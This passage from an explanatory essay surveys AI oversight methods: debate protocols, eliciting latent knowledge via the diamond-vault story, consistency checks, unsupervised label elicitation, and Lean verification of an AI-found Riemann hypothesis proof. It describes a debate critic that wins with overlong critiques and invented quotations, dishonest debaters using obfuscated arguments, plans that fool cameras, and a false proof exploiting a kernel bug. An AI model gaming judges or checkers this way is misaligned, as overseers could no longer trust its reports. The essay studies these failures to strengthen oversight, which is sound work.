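The critic also learned to exploit the judge. In early trials without a word limit, it won almost every debate by writing very long critiques. Kenton and colleagues limited critiques to 50 to 150 words, which solved the problem but left the critic little room to explain a subtle error. With an even weaker judge, the critic often invented quotations from the solution, and allowing a reply partly made up for this. In a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues, solutions became more accurate, but the critic increasingly won with spurious objections.

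Another test by Kenton and colleagues counts against the claim that telling a lie is harder than refuting one. They used the correct answers to reward a critic for convincing the judge of the right verdict. The critic could learn to recognise wrong solutions well, but it was slow to learn how to persuade the judge. So an opponent who knows an answer is wrong can still lose the debate.

The judge also ruled only on the final answer, so this experiment does not test whether debate trains models to write sound proofs.

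### False arguments that nobody can refute

An opponent may also know that an argument is wrong without being able to say where. Barnes and Christiano call this the obfuscated-arguments problem. Suppose a very large number is the product of two primes. A quick test can show that it isn't prime without revealing its factors. A dishonest debater claims that it is prime, divides the possible factors into ranges and says that none of the ranges contains one. The opponent knows that one of these claims is false, but would have to factor the number to find out which.

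If there are 1,000 ranges and any one of them could be the false one, checking 50 catches the lie only 5 per cent of the time. The judge can't simply side with the opponent, because a dishonest opponent could also insist that a long, correct proof has a mistake somewhere, and the two cases would look the same to the judge.

Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would defeat debate, since the opponent could explain to the judge why factoring is hard. But they found less obvious cases when people debated physics questions. The dishonest debater repeatedly chose a plausible supporting claim that would probably be true if the debater's answer were right and had an even chance of being true if the answer were wrong. After enough repetitions, the debater had either reached something true or collected enough plausible falsehoods to support the wrong answer. Barnes and Christiano conclude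 that debate can be trusted only when an argument is small enough to search for flaws, or robust enough that its conclusion is false only if many of its steps are false.

One way to avoid the problem is to make the proposer write out the entire argument so that the opponent can check every step. For a large program, the proposer would have to explain how and why each piece of code works. This loses much of the benefit of debate, which is that most of the argument never has to be written.

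### Asking for probabilities instead of the flaw

The prover-estimator protocol of Brown-Cohen and colleagues removes the need for the opponent to find the flaw. The prover divides its claim into subclaims, and the estimator assigns each combination of them a probability of being true. The prover then picks one subclaim and labels its estimated probability too high or too low. They repeat the process on that subclaim until they reach one that a person can judge. At each stage, the prover's reward increases with the gap between the estimate and the truth, or between the estimate and the estimator's later figures, but only if the prover was right about the direction of the error.

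Suppose the prover in the factoring example divides the possible factors into ten ranges. The estimator can determine that exactly one range contains a factor, but not which one, so it gives each range a 90 per cent chance of containing none. It can still assign zero probability to the number being prime. The prover now has to show that one of the estimates is wrong. If it bets that 90 per cent is too low for some range, and someone can check that range, it gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 the other time. Its average gain is 0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0, so a prover that can't tell which range contains a factor can't profit from hiding the flaw there.

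This works, but it also rules out some correct arguments. An estimator could give each step of a correct 1,000-step proof a 99.9 per cent chance of being right, while claiming that one of them must contain an error and so the proof is certainly wrong. Even a prover that can verify every step can show only that each estimate is too low by a tenth of a percentage point. To ensure that an honest prover can win, Brown-Cohen and colleagues assume that its argument is stable, meaning that if each subclaim has a probability of at most ε of being wrong, the probability that the conclusion changes is at most ρε, for some reasonably small number ρ.

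For example, suppose a claim is true if most of 99 studies support it, and 66 do. Seventeen of those 66, or about a quarter, would have to be wrong to change the majority, so ρ is about 4. If only 50 studies support the claim, one error would change the majority, and ρ is 50. For the 1,000-step proof, in which every step must hold, ρ is 1,000. The protocol may therefore reject a correct proof, but an honest estimator can still win on average against a false claim when the argument is unstable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest requiring debaters to prove mathematical subclaims in Lean and using their protocol for the rest.

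They also assume that the prover can answer all the subquestions in its own argument. The computing power the estimator needs stays comparable to the prover's only if each claim has few subclaims. The bound on the estimator's work includes a factor of 2³ᑫ, where q is the number of subclaims. This factor is 512 for three subclaims and about a billion for ten. An earlier version of the paper defined stability incorrectly, and its main theorem was wrong. Three of the current authors found the error, and the July 2026 version contains their repaired proof.

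Li and colleagues have since found a simpler protocol for the same kind of argument. The opponent can either show that the argument is too fragile, in which case the proposer loses, or choose a subclaim to dispute. If the proposer falsely says that two thirds of the studies support its claim, at least a quarter of the studies it cites must be wrong, so an opponent who picks one at random has at least a one-in-four chance of picking a wrong one. Over five levels, the chance of picking a wrong one every time is at least 1 in 4⁵, or 1 in 1,024. The debate may have to run thousands of times, but searching every branch with 99 studies at each level would mean checking about 9.5 billion items.

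This protocol's guarantee holds for every question, whereas the earlier one's holds only on average. Honesty is also the best strategy whatever the other side does. Li and colleagues prove that no protocol can do substantially better if it can use human judgement only by asking for verdicts, so the limit on long proofs looks fundamental, at least when people can only judge individual steps. Repeatedly halving a 1,000-step proof ten times does not help, because each split has a ρ of 2 and 2¹⁰ is again about 1,000.

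### When the judge gets the last step wrong

These theories assume the judge rules correctly on the final step. If the judge sometimes makes random errors there, the result can't be more reliable than that ruling, even with perfect debaters. However, such errors mainly slow training as long as J stays above zero.

The debaters also influence which step the judge sees. A judge who gets only one step in 1,000 wrong would rarely see that step if steps were chosen at random, but a debater who can predict the mistake may be able to steer the debate towards it. Some final steps are hard to judge because the two sides nearly agree. In one of Barnes and Christiano's physics debates, the largest disagreement was between probabilities of about 100 and 96 per cent. They say judges often needed to be at least 99 per cent confident to favour the honest side, a level they consider unreasonable to expect.

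If many judges share a weakness, dishonest debaters could learn to exploit it. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had 369 people judge debates about who was guilty in a detective story. When one side used manipulations such as jargon, padding or fallacies, judgements moved towards that side by an average of 8.6 percentage points, whether or not it was accusing the real culprit. The researchers kept only manipulations that had swayed at least one AI judge, so the effect may be smaller in ordinary debates. But debaters trained to win would be rewarded for finding such manipulations.

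## Honest reporting of what the model knows: the diamond vault problem

In a debate, the judge learns about a flaw only if an opponent can find and explain it. But the model that did the work may already have information about the flaw, in which case developers could try to train it to answer questions about its work truthfully. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) uses a story about a vault to explain why this is difficult.

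An AI system guards a diamond in a building full of sensors and machinery. Its plans are too complicated for people to follow. One part of the system, the predictor, forecasts what the camera will show if the system carries out a given plan. People rate the forecast footage instead of the plan itself, and the system picks a plan whose footage they would rate highly. One plan might stop a thief, while another might let the thief take the diamond and leave a picture of it in front of the camera. The footage would look the same, so the second plan is a case of deceptive inflation. Extra cameras would help only until the system found a plan that fooled all of them.

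However, the predictor must have taken the picture into account to forecast the footage correctly. Otherwise it would have forecast an empty pedestal. The information that the diamond is gone is therefore somewhere in the model. People who could extract that information could reject the plan without understanding it, because a "no" to "Is the diamond still there?" would be enough.

### Two reporters with the same training score

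Developers could add a second output, called the reporter, to the model. It would read the predictor's internal calculations and answer questions about them. Developers would train it on cases simple enough for people to label confidently, and hope that it also answered honestly in harder cases.

Two very different reporters would do equally well in this training. The direct translator translates what the predictor has computed into human terms. If the predictor tracks what is at each point in space, the translator finds the diamond's position and checks whether it is inside the vault. The human simulator uses only the plan and the forecast footage, and predicts what a person would conclude from them.

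| What happens | Label from people | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody touches the diamond | In the vault | In the vault | In the vault |
| A thief takes it in full view | Gone | Gone | Gone |
| A thief takes it behind an obviously fake picture | Gone | Gone | Gone |
| A thief takes it behind a perfect fake | No reliable label | Gone | In the vault |

The two reporters give different answers only in the last row, which people can't label, so more examples like those in the first three rows would not help. Mistaken labels would make things worse, because training would then favour the human simulator. If people wrongly wrote "in the vault" for 2 per cent of the training cases, the human simulator would match every label and the direct translator would match only 98 per cent.

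### A proof with a gap

The vault problem suggests defining an aligned model, for the purposes of oversight, as one that reports what it knows, including flaws that the judge cannot see. Christiano and colleagues set a narrower requirement, that the model must not give an answer it unambiguously knows is worse than another. They limit this to plain facts, such as where the diamond is, and leave out borderline cases.

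Suppose a model writes a 200-page proof. Lemma 40 holds only for finite sets, but the proof applies it to an infinite set on page 150. The developers have trained a reporter on undergraduate proofs in which mathematicians marked every gap, and they ask it whether every step follows. If the model has detected the gap, a direct translator answers "no". A human simulator gives the answer it predicts a good referee would give, which is "yes" if the referee would miss the gap. Both would have found all the gaps in the undergraduate proofs.

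The judge needs to understand very little under this definition, since someone who can't follow page 150 can still act on a "no" from the model. The definition also covers cases where a model falsely reports that it finished a task, provided it noticed that it hadn't.

The vault predictor must account for the tampering because the footage depends on it, but a model rewarded for proofs that referees accept gains little from detecting a gap that no referee would notice. If it never detected the gap, it would honestly answer that every step follows. The forum post *Is ELK enough?* raises the same difficulty for the vault. A predictor may never work out where the diamond is, and then even a perfect direct translator can answer wrongly.

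### What it means for a model to know something

To apply the definition, someone has to establish what the model knows. Christiano and colleagues have no formal definition of knowledge, but they list signs that together make a strong case that a model knows a fact: it uses the relevant words as people do, some feature of its calculations reliably tracks the fact, and this tracking partly explains why the model does well at its task. The last sign rules out accidental correlations. In the proof, such a feature might track whether a set is finite, and the model might rely on that feature to apply Lemma 40 correctly elsewhere.

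Other researchers use simpler tests. *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition* (2026) counts a model as having latent knowledge of a biomedical term if at least one of 50 sampled answers gives the term's correct identifier. This is reasonable for identifiers, which are hard to guess. It would be useless for testing whether a model knows if a step in a proof follows, because a model guessing yes or no at random would almost certainly be right at least once in 50 tries.

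Researchers can also look inside the model. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* trained models to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt, then used linear probes, which compute a weighted sum of a model's internal activations. The probes usually recovered the correct answer even when the model's output was wrong. This is good evidence that a model can contain an answer it doesn't give, but the researchers had planted the errors and knew the right answers.

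Newer methods produce explanations in words. *Split Personality Training* (2026) trains a second persona within the model to reveal what the first leaves out. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) translates activations into ordinary language without labelled examples. Convincing explanations may still be wrong, so these methods also need tests on models whose knowledge is already established.

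A model may use its knowledge in one setting and not in another. The online post *retrospective on my unsupervised elicitation challenge* describes a fill-in-the-blanks exercise from an Ancient Greek textbook. Claude Opus 4.6 got some accents wrong in the exercise, but got them all right when it translated the same passage from English. The challenge was to get the correct answers out of the model without knowing any Greek. There were a little over 20 entries, and none that used Opus 4.6 succeeded. Most people asked the model to check its work or to pick the best of many attempts, but it rarely checked the accents. The person who set the challenge knew what to ask about and could get the right answers.

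Nothing suggests that Opus 4.6 was hiding anything, and its successor, Opus 4.7, solved the exercise on the first attempt once the author turned on its reasoning mode. The author regards the case as a failure of both alignment and capability. It shows how hard it is to elicit a model's knowledge of a subject without knowing the subject oneself. Someone who can't follow a proof doesn't know to ask about Lemma 40, and so is in the same position as the people who knew no Greek.

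### Proposals and counterexamples

Christiano and colleagues test proposed solutions through a game. One player proposes a way of training the reporter, and the other describes a possible world in which that training would produce something like the human simulator. Even one unlikely world is enough to reject the proposal, because they want a method that works however the model reasons.

Some proposals try to get better labels. For example, a person could operate the vault, try to fool colleagues who are watching, and then label what really happened. A reporter that imitated the colleagues would make mistakes in training, but one that imitated the most careful possible observer would not. That second reporter would check for every software weakness a person could think of, but it would still miss an attack that relied on physics nobody knows.

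AI assistants could teach people that physics, perhaps through debate. But even if the assistants were perfectly honest, the teaching might cost far more than training the predictor did. For example, a network might predict how proteins fold long before anyone could afford to train one that also explained why. If so, the reporter could imitate the best-informed person the developers could afford to teach.

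People could instead adopt the predictor's own model of the world. This model might represent atoms but not diamonds, in which case someone would still have to work out which atoms made up the diamond.

Other proposals leave the labels alone and penalise features that the human simulator is likely to have.

| What training penalises | Why this might favour the direct translator | Counterexample |
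|---|---|---|
| Complexity | Translating a few concepts should be simpler than imitating a person's whole way of reasoning | The larger the predictor, the more complicated the translation, while the person stays the same |
| Computing time | The translator can reuse the predictor's work | Imitating a person may still be quicker if the predictor is very large |
| Use of results that the predictor computes late | The diamond's position comes before the footage | Once a thief has disabled the camera, what people will believe is settled before the theft is |
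| Working with many different predictors | A translator fits only one predictor, while a simulator needs only the footage | A simulator can check for the expected predictor and answer nonsense if it finds another |
| Inconsistency between cases | A simulator reports tampering only when it is visible, even if two cases are nearly identical | A dishonest reporter can learn to keep its answers consistent |

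In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center, where the three had written their report, offered prizes for new ideas. It received 197 proposals and awarded 32 prizes, according to its *ELK prize results*. One winner, Sam Marks, proposed that the reporter's answers should change gradually when the world does. For example, a thief might take one second to raise a fake picture in front of the camera, or half a second, or a quarter, or so little time that the picture goes up between two frames. At that point the human simulator's answer suddenly switches from "gone" to "in the vault", although almost nothing has changed. The counterexample is a predictor that stores its view of the world as sentences. Adding "not" is a small change to a sentence but can reverse its meaning, so honest answers would jump as well.

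These counterexamples show that none of the methods is guaranteed to work, but they don't show that ordinary training would usually produce a human simulator. Christiano thought there was perhaps a 50 per cent chance that some method works in every case. A developer might reasonably accept a method that fails only in strange circumstances, but would struggle to tell whether those circumstances applied.

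*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) trains a model to respond to evaluators of varying quality, then asks it for the response that an ideal evaluator would want. The model must therefore extrapolate beyond the best evaluator it saw in training. The vault problem arises here too, because the model could extrapolate towards the truth or towards the verdict of a very careful person.

### Answers that contradict each other

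People can catch some errors without knowing the truth, because true answers never contradict one another. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) turns this into a general test. The test uses questions whose correct answers must be related in a known way, and checks whether the model's answers are related in the same way. If they are not, at least one is wrong, though the check doesn't show which.

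"Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks" tested Leela Chess Zero, a chess program that plays far better than any person. The program scores each position from −1 (a certain loss) to 1 (a certain win). Nobody can say the right score for a difficult position, but even a beginner knows that some pairs of positions should have the same score.

| Change that should not affect the score | Positions tested | Score changed by more than 0.25 | By more than 0.5 |
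|---|---|---|---|
| Rotating or reflecting a board without pawns | 200,000 | 0.6% | 0.09% |
| Playing the program's recommended move | 400,000 | 0.2% | 0.03% |
| Playing the only legal move | 400,000 | 0.05% | 0.01% |
| Swapping the two sides | 400,000 | 0.01% | under 0.01% |

Large errors were rare but could be serious. In one position from a master-level game, the program gave Black a 68 per cent chance of winning and recommended a move, but after that move it gave Black no chance. When the program searched eight times as many positions, the number of failures fell only by a factor of 3 to 6.6. A search designed to find inconsistent positions found up to nine times as many failures as random sampling did. A low failure rate on ordinary positions may therefore be a poor guide to the failure rate on positions chosen to cause failures.

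Fluri and colleagues also asked OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to forecast future events. The table shows how often the answers broke a rule by a wide margin. For the last column, the researchers prompted GPT-4 to work out the opposite question and answer both together.

| Rule | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | GPT-4, opposite question added |
|---|---|---|---|
| The chances of an event and its opposite add up to 100% | 52.6% | 10.9% | 2.9% |
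| Rewording a question does not change the answer | 30.8% | 12.5% | 17.3% |
| Totals never fall and record times never rise | 42.0% | 16.0% | not tested |
| Conditional probabilities obey Bayes' rule | 68.6% | 58.8% | 68.6% |

The new prompt nearly eliminated one kind of contradiction but did not reduce the others. The increases in the last column are small enough to be due to chance. The rates for Bayes' rule, P(A given B) × P(B) = P(B given A) × P(A), are high partly because its test was stricter. The researchers took the square root of the difference between the two sides before applying their threshold of 0.2, so a difference of just over 0.04 counted as a large violation.

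A set of answers must be consistent to be entirely correct, but consistent answers can still be wrong. A forecaster who gave every event a 50 per cent chance, whatever the conditions, would pass the tests for opposites, rewording and Bayes' rule without knowing anything. In the vault, a human simulator that imitated a consistent person would give the answer "the diamond is in its place, the camera is working and the thief left with nothing", which is consistent but entirely false.

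A failed check also doesn't prove dishonesty. A model with contradictory beliefs would fail by reporting them truthfully. A mathematician checking the 200-page proof could ask the model to calculate a small case of the theorem in a separate conversation. If the result contradicted the theorem, either the calculation or the proof would be wrong, but the model might have believed both.

### Labels without a labeller

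Researchers have also used consistency to create training labels. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, developed Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), in which a model labels examples without any help from people. The method searches for the set of labels with the highest score

U = α · P − I

where I counts contradictions, such as two different answers to the same question that both have the label "true", and α sets the balance between the two terms. To calculate P, the model looks at each example in turn, with the labels of all the others, and assigns a probability to that example's label. P is the sum of the logarithms of these probabilities. If four labels each get a probability of 0.9, P is 4 × log 0.9 = −0.42. If each gets 0.5, P is −2.77. Labels that follow a single idea the model understands are easy to predict from one another, so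 they score well. Without I, the method can end up giving every example the same label, which also makes the labels easy to predict.

The search starts with about eight random labels and adds or revises one at a time, repairing any contradictions. It keeps changes that raise the score and occasionally accepts one that lowers it, especially early on. Wen and colleagues then trained Llama models on the resulting labels.

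| Task | Accuracy with ICM's labels | Accuracy with other labels |
|---|---|---|
| Judging solutions to school mathematics problems | 77.0% | 78.1% (correct labels) |
| Telling true answers from common misconceptions | 90.9% | 92.0% (correct labels) |
| Telling which of two blog posts a man wrote | 79.7% | 80.5% (correct labels) |
| Choosing the more helpful and harmless answer | 68.0% | 65.5% (labels from people) |

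The blog-post task is the most relevant to the vault. Five people who tried it were right only about 60 per cent of the time, and a model that simulated them would have scored about the same. ICM scored about 80 per cent, so it evidently drew out something other than those people's judgement. But it can find only ideas that are already prominent in the model. When the researchers defined the better of two poems as the one that mentioned the sun, ICM did no better than guessing.

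They also used a version of ICM to train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. On average it scored as well as one trained with Anthropic's production-grade human labels, but it did worse at mathematics and coding. They suspect the human labels are better for tasks like these, which have clear right answers.

*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) offers a theory of why this works. Searching for coherent labels keeps the result close to the original model, which learned from so much text that it is the best available approximation to the process that generates such data. The theory also suggests that the search may not correct a mistake that ran through most of the text, such as the aether in nineteenth-century physics, because that mistake would be coherent too.

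Other work extended the method to opinions and morals. *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) tested it on questions about global opinions and reports 71.7 per cent accuracy with ICM's labels and 71.2 per cent with correct labels. Equally accurate but less coherent labels did worse, so the benefit does not come from accuracy alone. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (2026), a reward model trained on ICM's labels judged moral questions almost as well as one trained on human labels. Both results concern what people think, which a human simulator would also get right, so they are weak evidence that ICM can find truths people cannot judge.

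### When truth is not the most prominent pattern

Coherent labels may follow a pattern that has nothing to do with truth. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested for this in several methods that use no labels, or only labels for easier tasks. One of them repeatedly feeds the model's own answers back to it as examples, and produces labels about as accurate as ICM's with less compute. The paper did not test ICM itself.

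In one experiment, researchers gave Llama models pairs of solutions to school mathematics problems, one right and one wrong, and added a distraction to one of the two at random. Extra punctuation changed the accuracy of most of the methods tested by less than 5 points. A note saying that a character agreed with the solution lowered it by more than 10 points. On a set of political statements, the prompt asked whether each statement was factually correct, but nearly all the methods sorted the statements by political leaning instead.

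Unbalanced data caused further problems. The researchers trained the methods on sequences of computer commands, at least 99 per cent of which were safe, and then used the methods to rank safe and malicious sequences. No method that used these examples scored above 0.75, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A probe trained only on labelled comparisons of numbers, such as whether one is larger than another, scored 0.87 with the larger Llama model but only 0.67 with the smaller one.

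The methods were also about as confident on political questions with no factual answer as on mathematics. The researchers' blog post, *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, adds that the stand-in for ICM that needs less compute marked every politically liberal answer as correct. Combining several methods, or adding labels from easier tasks, helped only in some cases.

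All three problems could affect a search for gaps in proofs. The most prominent difference between two proofs might be their notation or how famous the theorem is, most of the available proofs might be correct, and the model might be unable to determine whether some of them are. Canavan and colleagues had the right answers, so they could see the methods fail. A developer using the same methods on proofs nobody can check would get confident, consistent labels for every proof, even if the labels had nothing to do with gaps.

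## The Riemann hypothesis proof that no one has read

A program can check a proof that no person can follow, if the author writes it in a language suited to checking. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in one such language, Lean. He found it with Anthropic's model Claude. It has about 17 million lines in 175,187 files, and no paper came with it. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that written versions had run to more than 250,000 pages.

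Bernhard Riemann proposed the hypothesis in 1859. It concerns the zeros of the zeta function, which are the complex numbers at which the function equals 0. These zeros determine how the prime numbers are spread among the whole numbers. Some lie at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and Riemann conjectured that all the others have a real part of 1/2. If he was right, the number of primes below x differs from a standard estimate by not much more than the square root of x.

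Jay (2026) reported in *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行* that only one of the proof's files contained comments when Alpöge released it. The final argument needs 6.6 per cent of the code, and the rest builds the tools it uses. Alpöge had not yet mastered large parts of the mathematics. Yet within a day, the people who maintain Lean and its library, Mathlib, declared "full confidence" in the proof in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026).

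### How Lean checks a proof

In Lean, a proof of "if A, then B" is a function that takes a proof of A and returns a proof of B. Suppose a function turns any proof that a number is divisible by 4 into a proof that the number is even, and an author applies it to a proof about 12. Lean's kernel, which checks proofs, works out what the proof about 12 establishes. The kernel accepts the result as a proof that 12 is even if that statement is "12 is divisible by 4", and rejects the step if it is anything else, such as "12 is divisible by 3". A long proof contains a vast number of steps, but each is about this simple.

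The kernel is a small program. The rest of Lean is much larger and fills in details that authors leave out, but the kernel rechecks the result, so a mistake there can't make a false theorem pass. The same is true of a mistake by an AI model that writes Lean code. Readers can accept the proof without trusting Claude's reasoning or Alpöge's judgement, but they do have to trust the kernel and whoever checked that the formal statement expresses the intended theorem.

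In an October essay on OpenAI's release that month, DeMillo and Lipton argue that checking a proof in Lean only hides the need for trust, because anyone who accepts the proof must trust the kernel, the compiler that built it, the operating system and the model that produced the argument. They are right about the software, but the model doesn't belong on the list, because a sound kernel rejects a wrong step however it was produced.

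### Four questions about AI-written code

Eight days before the release, Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London published *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) on the Xena blog. The post lists four questions to ask before believing that AI-written Lean code proves a theorem. The Lean and Mathlib communities used these questions as their criteria.

| Buzzard's question | Answer for the Riemann hypothesis | What the answer rests on |
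|---|---|---|
| 1. Does the formal statement match the theorem people mean? | Yes | Experts in Lean and number theory had vetted the statement in Mathlib |
| 2. Does the code compile? | Yes | Dozens of people compiled it and obtained the same exported proof |
| 3. Does the code prove that statement? | Yes | Two comparison programs, Comparator and con-leche's compare mode |
| 4. Does the proof exploit a bug in the kernel? | Almost certainly not | Lean's official kernel and several independent checkers accepted it |

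The first question was unusually easy to answer here, though it can be the hardest for theorems whose definitions Mathlib lacks. Mathlib states the hypothesis in one line: if the zeta function is zero at s, and s is neither 1 nor one of −2, −4, −6 and so on, then the real part of s is 1/2. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) described this statement long before the proof existed, so nobody could have worded it to suit Claude's argument.

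Compiling the code mainly required computing power. Jay reports that the original took 21 hours to compile on a powerful rented machine. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at an earlier project, its 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his computer ran out of memory. He declined to make any claims about that proof until Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 cores.

Code can compile without proving the theorem in its title. An author could redefine a term so that a familiar statement becomes trivial, or add the conclusion as an axiom. To rule this out, the community wrote a separate file that imported only Mathlib and contained the statement with a placeholder for the proof. Comparator and con-leche then confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched that statement exactly. Andrew Sutherland of MIT also found that the proof depends only on Lean's three standard axioms and that its copy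 of Mathlib matched the official one byte for byte (Sutherland 2026, *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*).

Some critics complained that definitions in the middle of the proof were vacuous, according to Number 10's *Dueling Proofs and the Pace of Real Peer Review* (2026). Such definitions could mislead readers trying to learn from the intermediate results. They don't affect the theorem, because its final statement uses only Mathlib's definitions and the kernel has checked every step that leads to it.

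For the fourth question, the community exported the proof as plain data, so that no malicious code in the original files could interfere with the checkers. The export is about 62 gigabytes. Nanoda, a checker that Chris Bailey wrote in Rust, accepted it in 28 minutes on 80 processor threads, and con-leche took just over three minutes on 64. The versions of con-leche and its sister program con-ron that came with Lean did not support one kind of definition in the proof and stopped without accepting or rejecting it, so Sutherland had to use a newer con-leche.

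Sutherland and Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo both ran the checks with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, so a Claude model helped to test a proof that Claude had written. Both mathematicians published enough for others to repeat the checks, and others did. It would be worrying if the agent's report were the only evidence for the result.

### The false proof that passed two checkers

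The fourth question was practical, because Lean's kernel had accepted a false proof four months earlier. On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar published a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, produced with the help of AI, that exploited a bug in the kernel. The conjecture says that any positive whole number will eventually reach 1 if you keep halving it when it is even and tripling it and adding one when it is odd. Starting from 6, for example, gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2, 1.

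Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, explained the bug in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (2026). Lean users define objects such as lists and trees by specifying how to build them. When one such definition used another in a certain way, the kernel dropped any part that played no role in the construction, and so never checked it. A user could put a badly formed expression there and derive a contradiction, and in standard logic anything follows from a contradiction. On 28 July Kiran Gopinathan reduced the false proof to its essentials and reported the bug, and Lean's developers had a fix within an hour.

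A model trained against such a kernel could in principle learn to use one trick for every theorem, as the small arithmetic models did with the word "python". Joachim Breitner, who works on Lean, writes in *Riemann con leche* (2026) that he has not seen an AI agent try to exploit a Lean bug unless someone told it to. That is reassuring, but it is only one developer's observation.

The disproof had also passed nanoda, an independent checker meant to catch this sort of error. Lawrence Paulson, who developed the rival system Isabelle, responded that he knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught an error that a kernel missed. In *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026), he compared such checkers to a spare car that you tow everywhere, only to find that it doesn't work either.

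DeMillo and Lipton attribute nanoda's failure to "shared architectural blind spots", but de Moura's account contradicts this. Nanoda did check the spot that the official kernel skipped. It failed because of a different bug, which its developers had fixed a week before the Lean bug was reported, so the false disproof passed only an old version of nanoda. The disproof needed both of these unrelated bugs, and it exploited them by using the kind of expression that the old nanoda wrongly accepted in the spot that the kernel skipped. A third checker, lean4lean, did share the kernel's bug, because its author had copied that part of the official design.

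If a proof must pass two checkers that each let through one false proof in a thousand, and their errors are independent, only one false proof in a million gets past both. Lean4lean added no protection against this bug, much as the AI judges that made the same mistakes counted as only a few independent votes. After the Collatz case, Daniel Selsam of OpenAI used an AI system to find more bugs in the official kernel, and nanoda caught all of them. This partly answers Paulson, although researchers went looking for these bugs and nobody had used them in a published proof.

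In October, Lean began to include four extra checkers, as de Moura announced in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (2026). The most important is con-leche, because it comes with a proof that it cannot accept a contradiction, assuming that ordinary set theory contains none. Con-ron is a version of con-leche in another programming language, which guards against faults in the software used to build con-leche. This assurance is partly circular, because Claude wrote con-leche and its proof under Breitner's supervision, and Lean's official kernel checked that proof. But nanoda, which has a separate origin, would also have had to accept a false proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

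### A draft that people could read

On the day of Alpöge's release, Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted a 940-page draft by the mathematician Alessandro Masullo. It claimed to prove a generalised form of the hypothesis, which Alpöge's code also covers. Masullo had worked on it for 12 years without AI, according to EconoTimes' *Stanford Professor Releases Draft Claiming General Riemann Hypothesis Proof* (2026). Brian Conrad, a number theorist at Stanford, had been reading the draft closely for months, and Vakil wrote in *Hurried Announcement* (2026) that it was "so far looking good". Torres reports that about eight hours later Vakil added a note saying that several readers had found problems in the draft with the help of different AI models.

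The comparison is harsh on the draft because Masullo and Vakil had planned to polish it for another year. Conrad described it as "undergoing major revision" and said the publicity around Alpöge's proof had forced them to choose between releasing an unfinished paper and watching a company take the credit first. The problems may be repairable. Andrew Wiles's 1993 proof of Fermat's Last Theorem had a serious gap, which he and Richard Taylor fixed the following year.

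Still, a leading expert had spent months on 940 pages without determining whether the argument worked, while machines determined this for 17 million lines in about a day. The models that readers used on Masullo's draft were fallible and could only suggest where people should look.

One advantage of the draft over the Lean code is that mathematicians can argue about it. A reader who finds a gap can ask what Masullo meant there, and may take a useful idea from the surrounding pages even if the proof fails.

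### What mathematicians wanted

Two months before Alpöge's release, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, published the declaration *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, 2026). They wrote that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for the main goal of conceptual understanding. It had been a good proxy because nobody could solve a famous problem without new insights, which other mathematicians then spent years discussing and simplifying, ideally until students could learn them from a textbook. Once a model can produce the solution alone, a solved problem no longer shows that any person understands more.

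The medallists use "misalignment" to mean a conflict between the goals of AI companies and those of mathematicians, which is not the usual sense of the word. If Alpöge asked for a proof, Claude supplied one. The medallists object that the request, and the check that confirms it was met, leave out most of what mathematicians value in a proof.

DeMillo and Lipton go further and say that an unreadable machine proof doesn't function as a proof. In 1979, with Alan Perlis, they argued that a theorem becomes accepted through a social process in which people read it, criticise it, generalise it and use its methods elsewhere. They see a proof as a message from one mathematician to others, whereas a Lean certificate conveys only whether the proof was verified. They add that even an error-free certificate would be almost useless if a graduate student could learn nothing from the argument.

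Their position seems strongest on what a reader gains from a proof and weakest on correctness. They predict that for truly interesting theorems formal provers "will always report *FAILED*", and the Riemann proof is a counterexample. Knowing only that the proof passed is also more useful than they allow. Mathematicians have proved many results of the form "if the Riemann hypothesis is true, then X", and each X is now a theorem, even if no one understands why the hypothesis holds.

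*The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* (2026), a history of how mathematicians check proofs, grants that mathematicians accept proofs through a social process but argues that De Millo, Lipton and Perlis were wrong about where that process would end up. Its main example is the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to pack spheres. Thomas Hales announced a proof in 1998 that combined 250 pages with three gigabytes of computation. Referees could not certify it, but a formal proof eventually did. The acceptance of Alpöge's proof depended just as much on people, who vetted a one-line statement, compared the output of several checkers and repeated one another's runs, but did not have to read the argument.

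Hales and the medallists differ on what mathematics is for. In *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (2026), Hales says that the consistency of mathematics and its reliability "in support of science and civilization" are what matter to him. By that standard, the Riemann proof succeeds as it stands. Buzzard's four questions are also about reliability, and he considers a Lean check an important signal once somebody has answered them.

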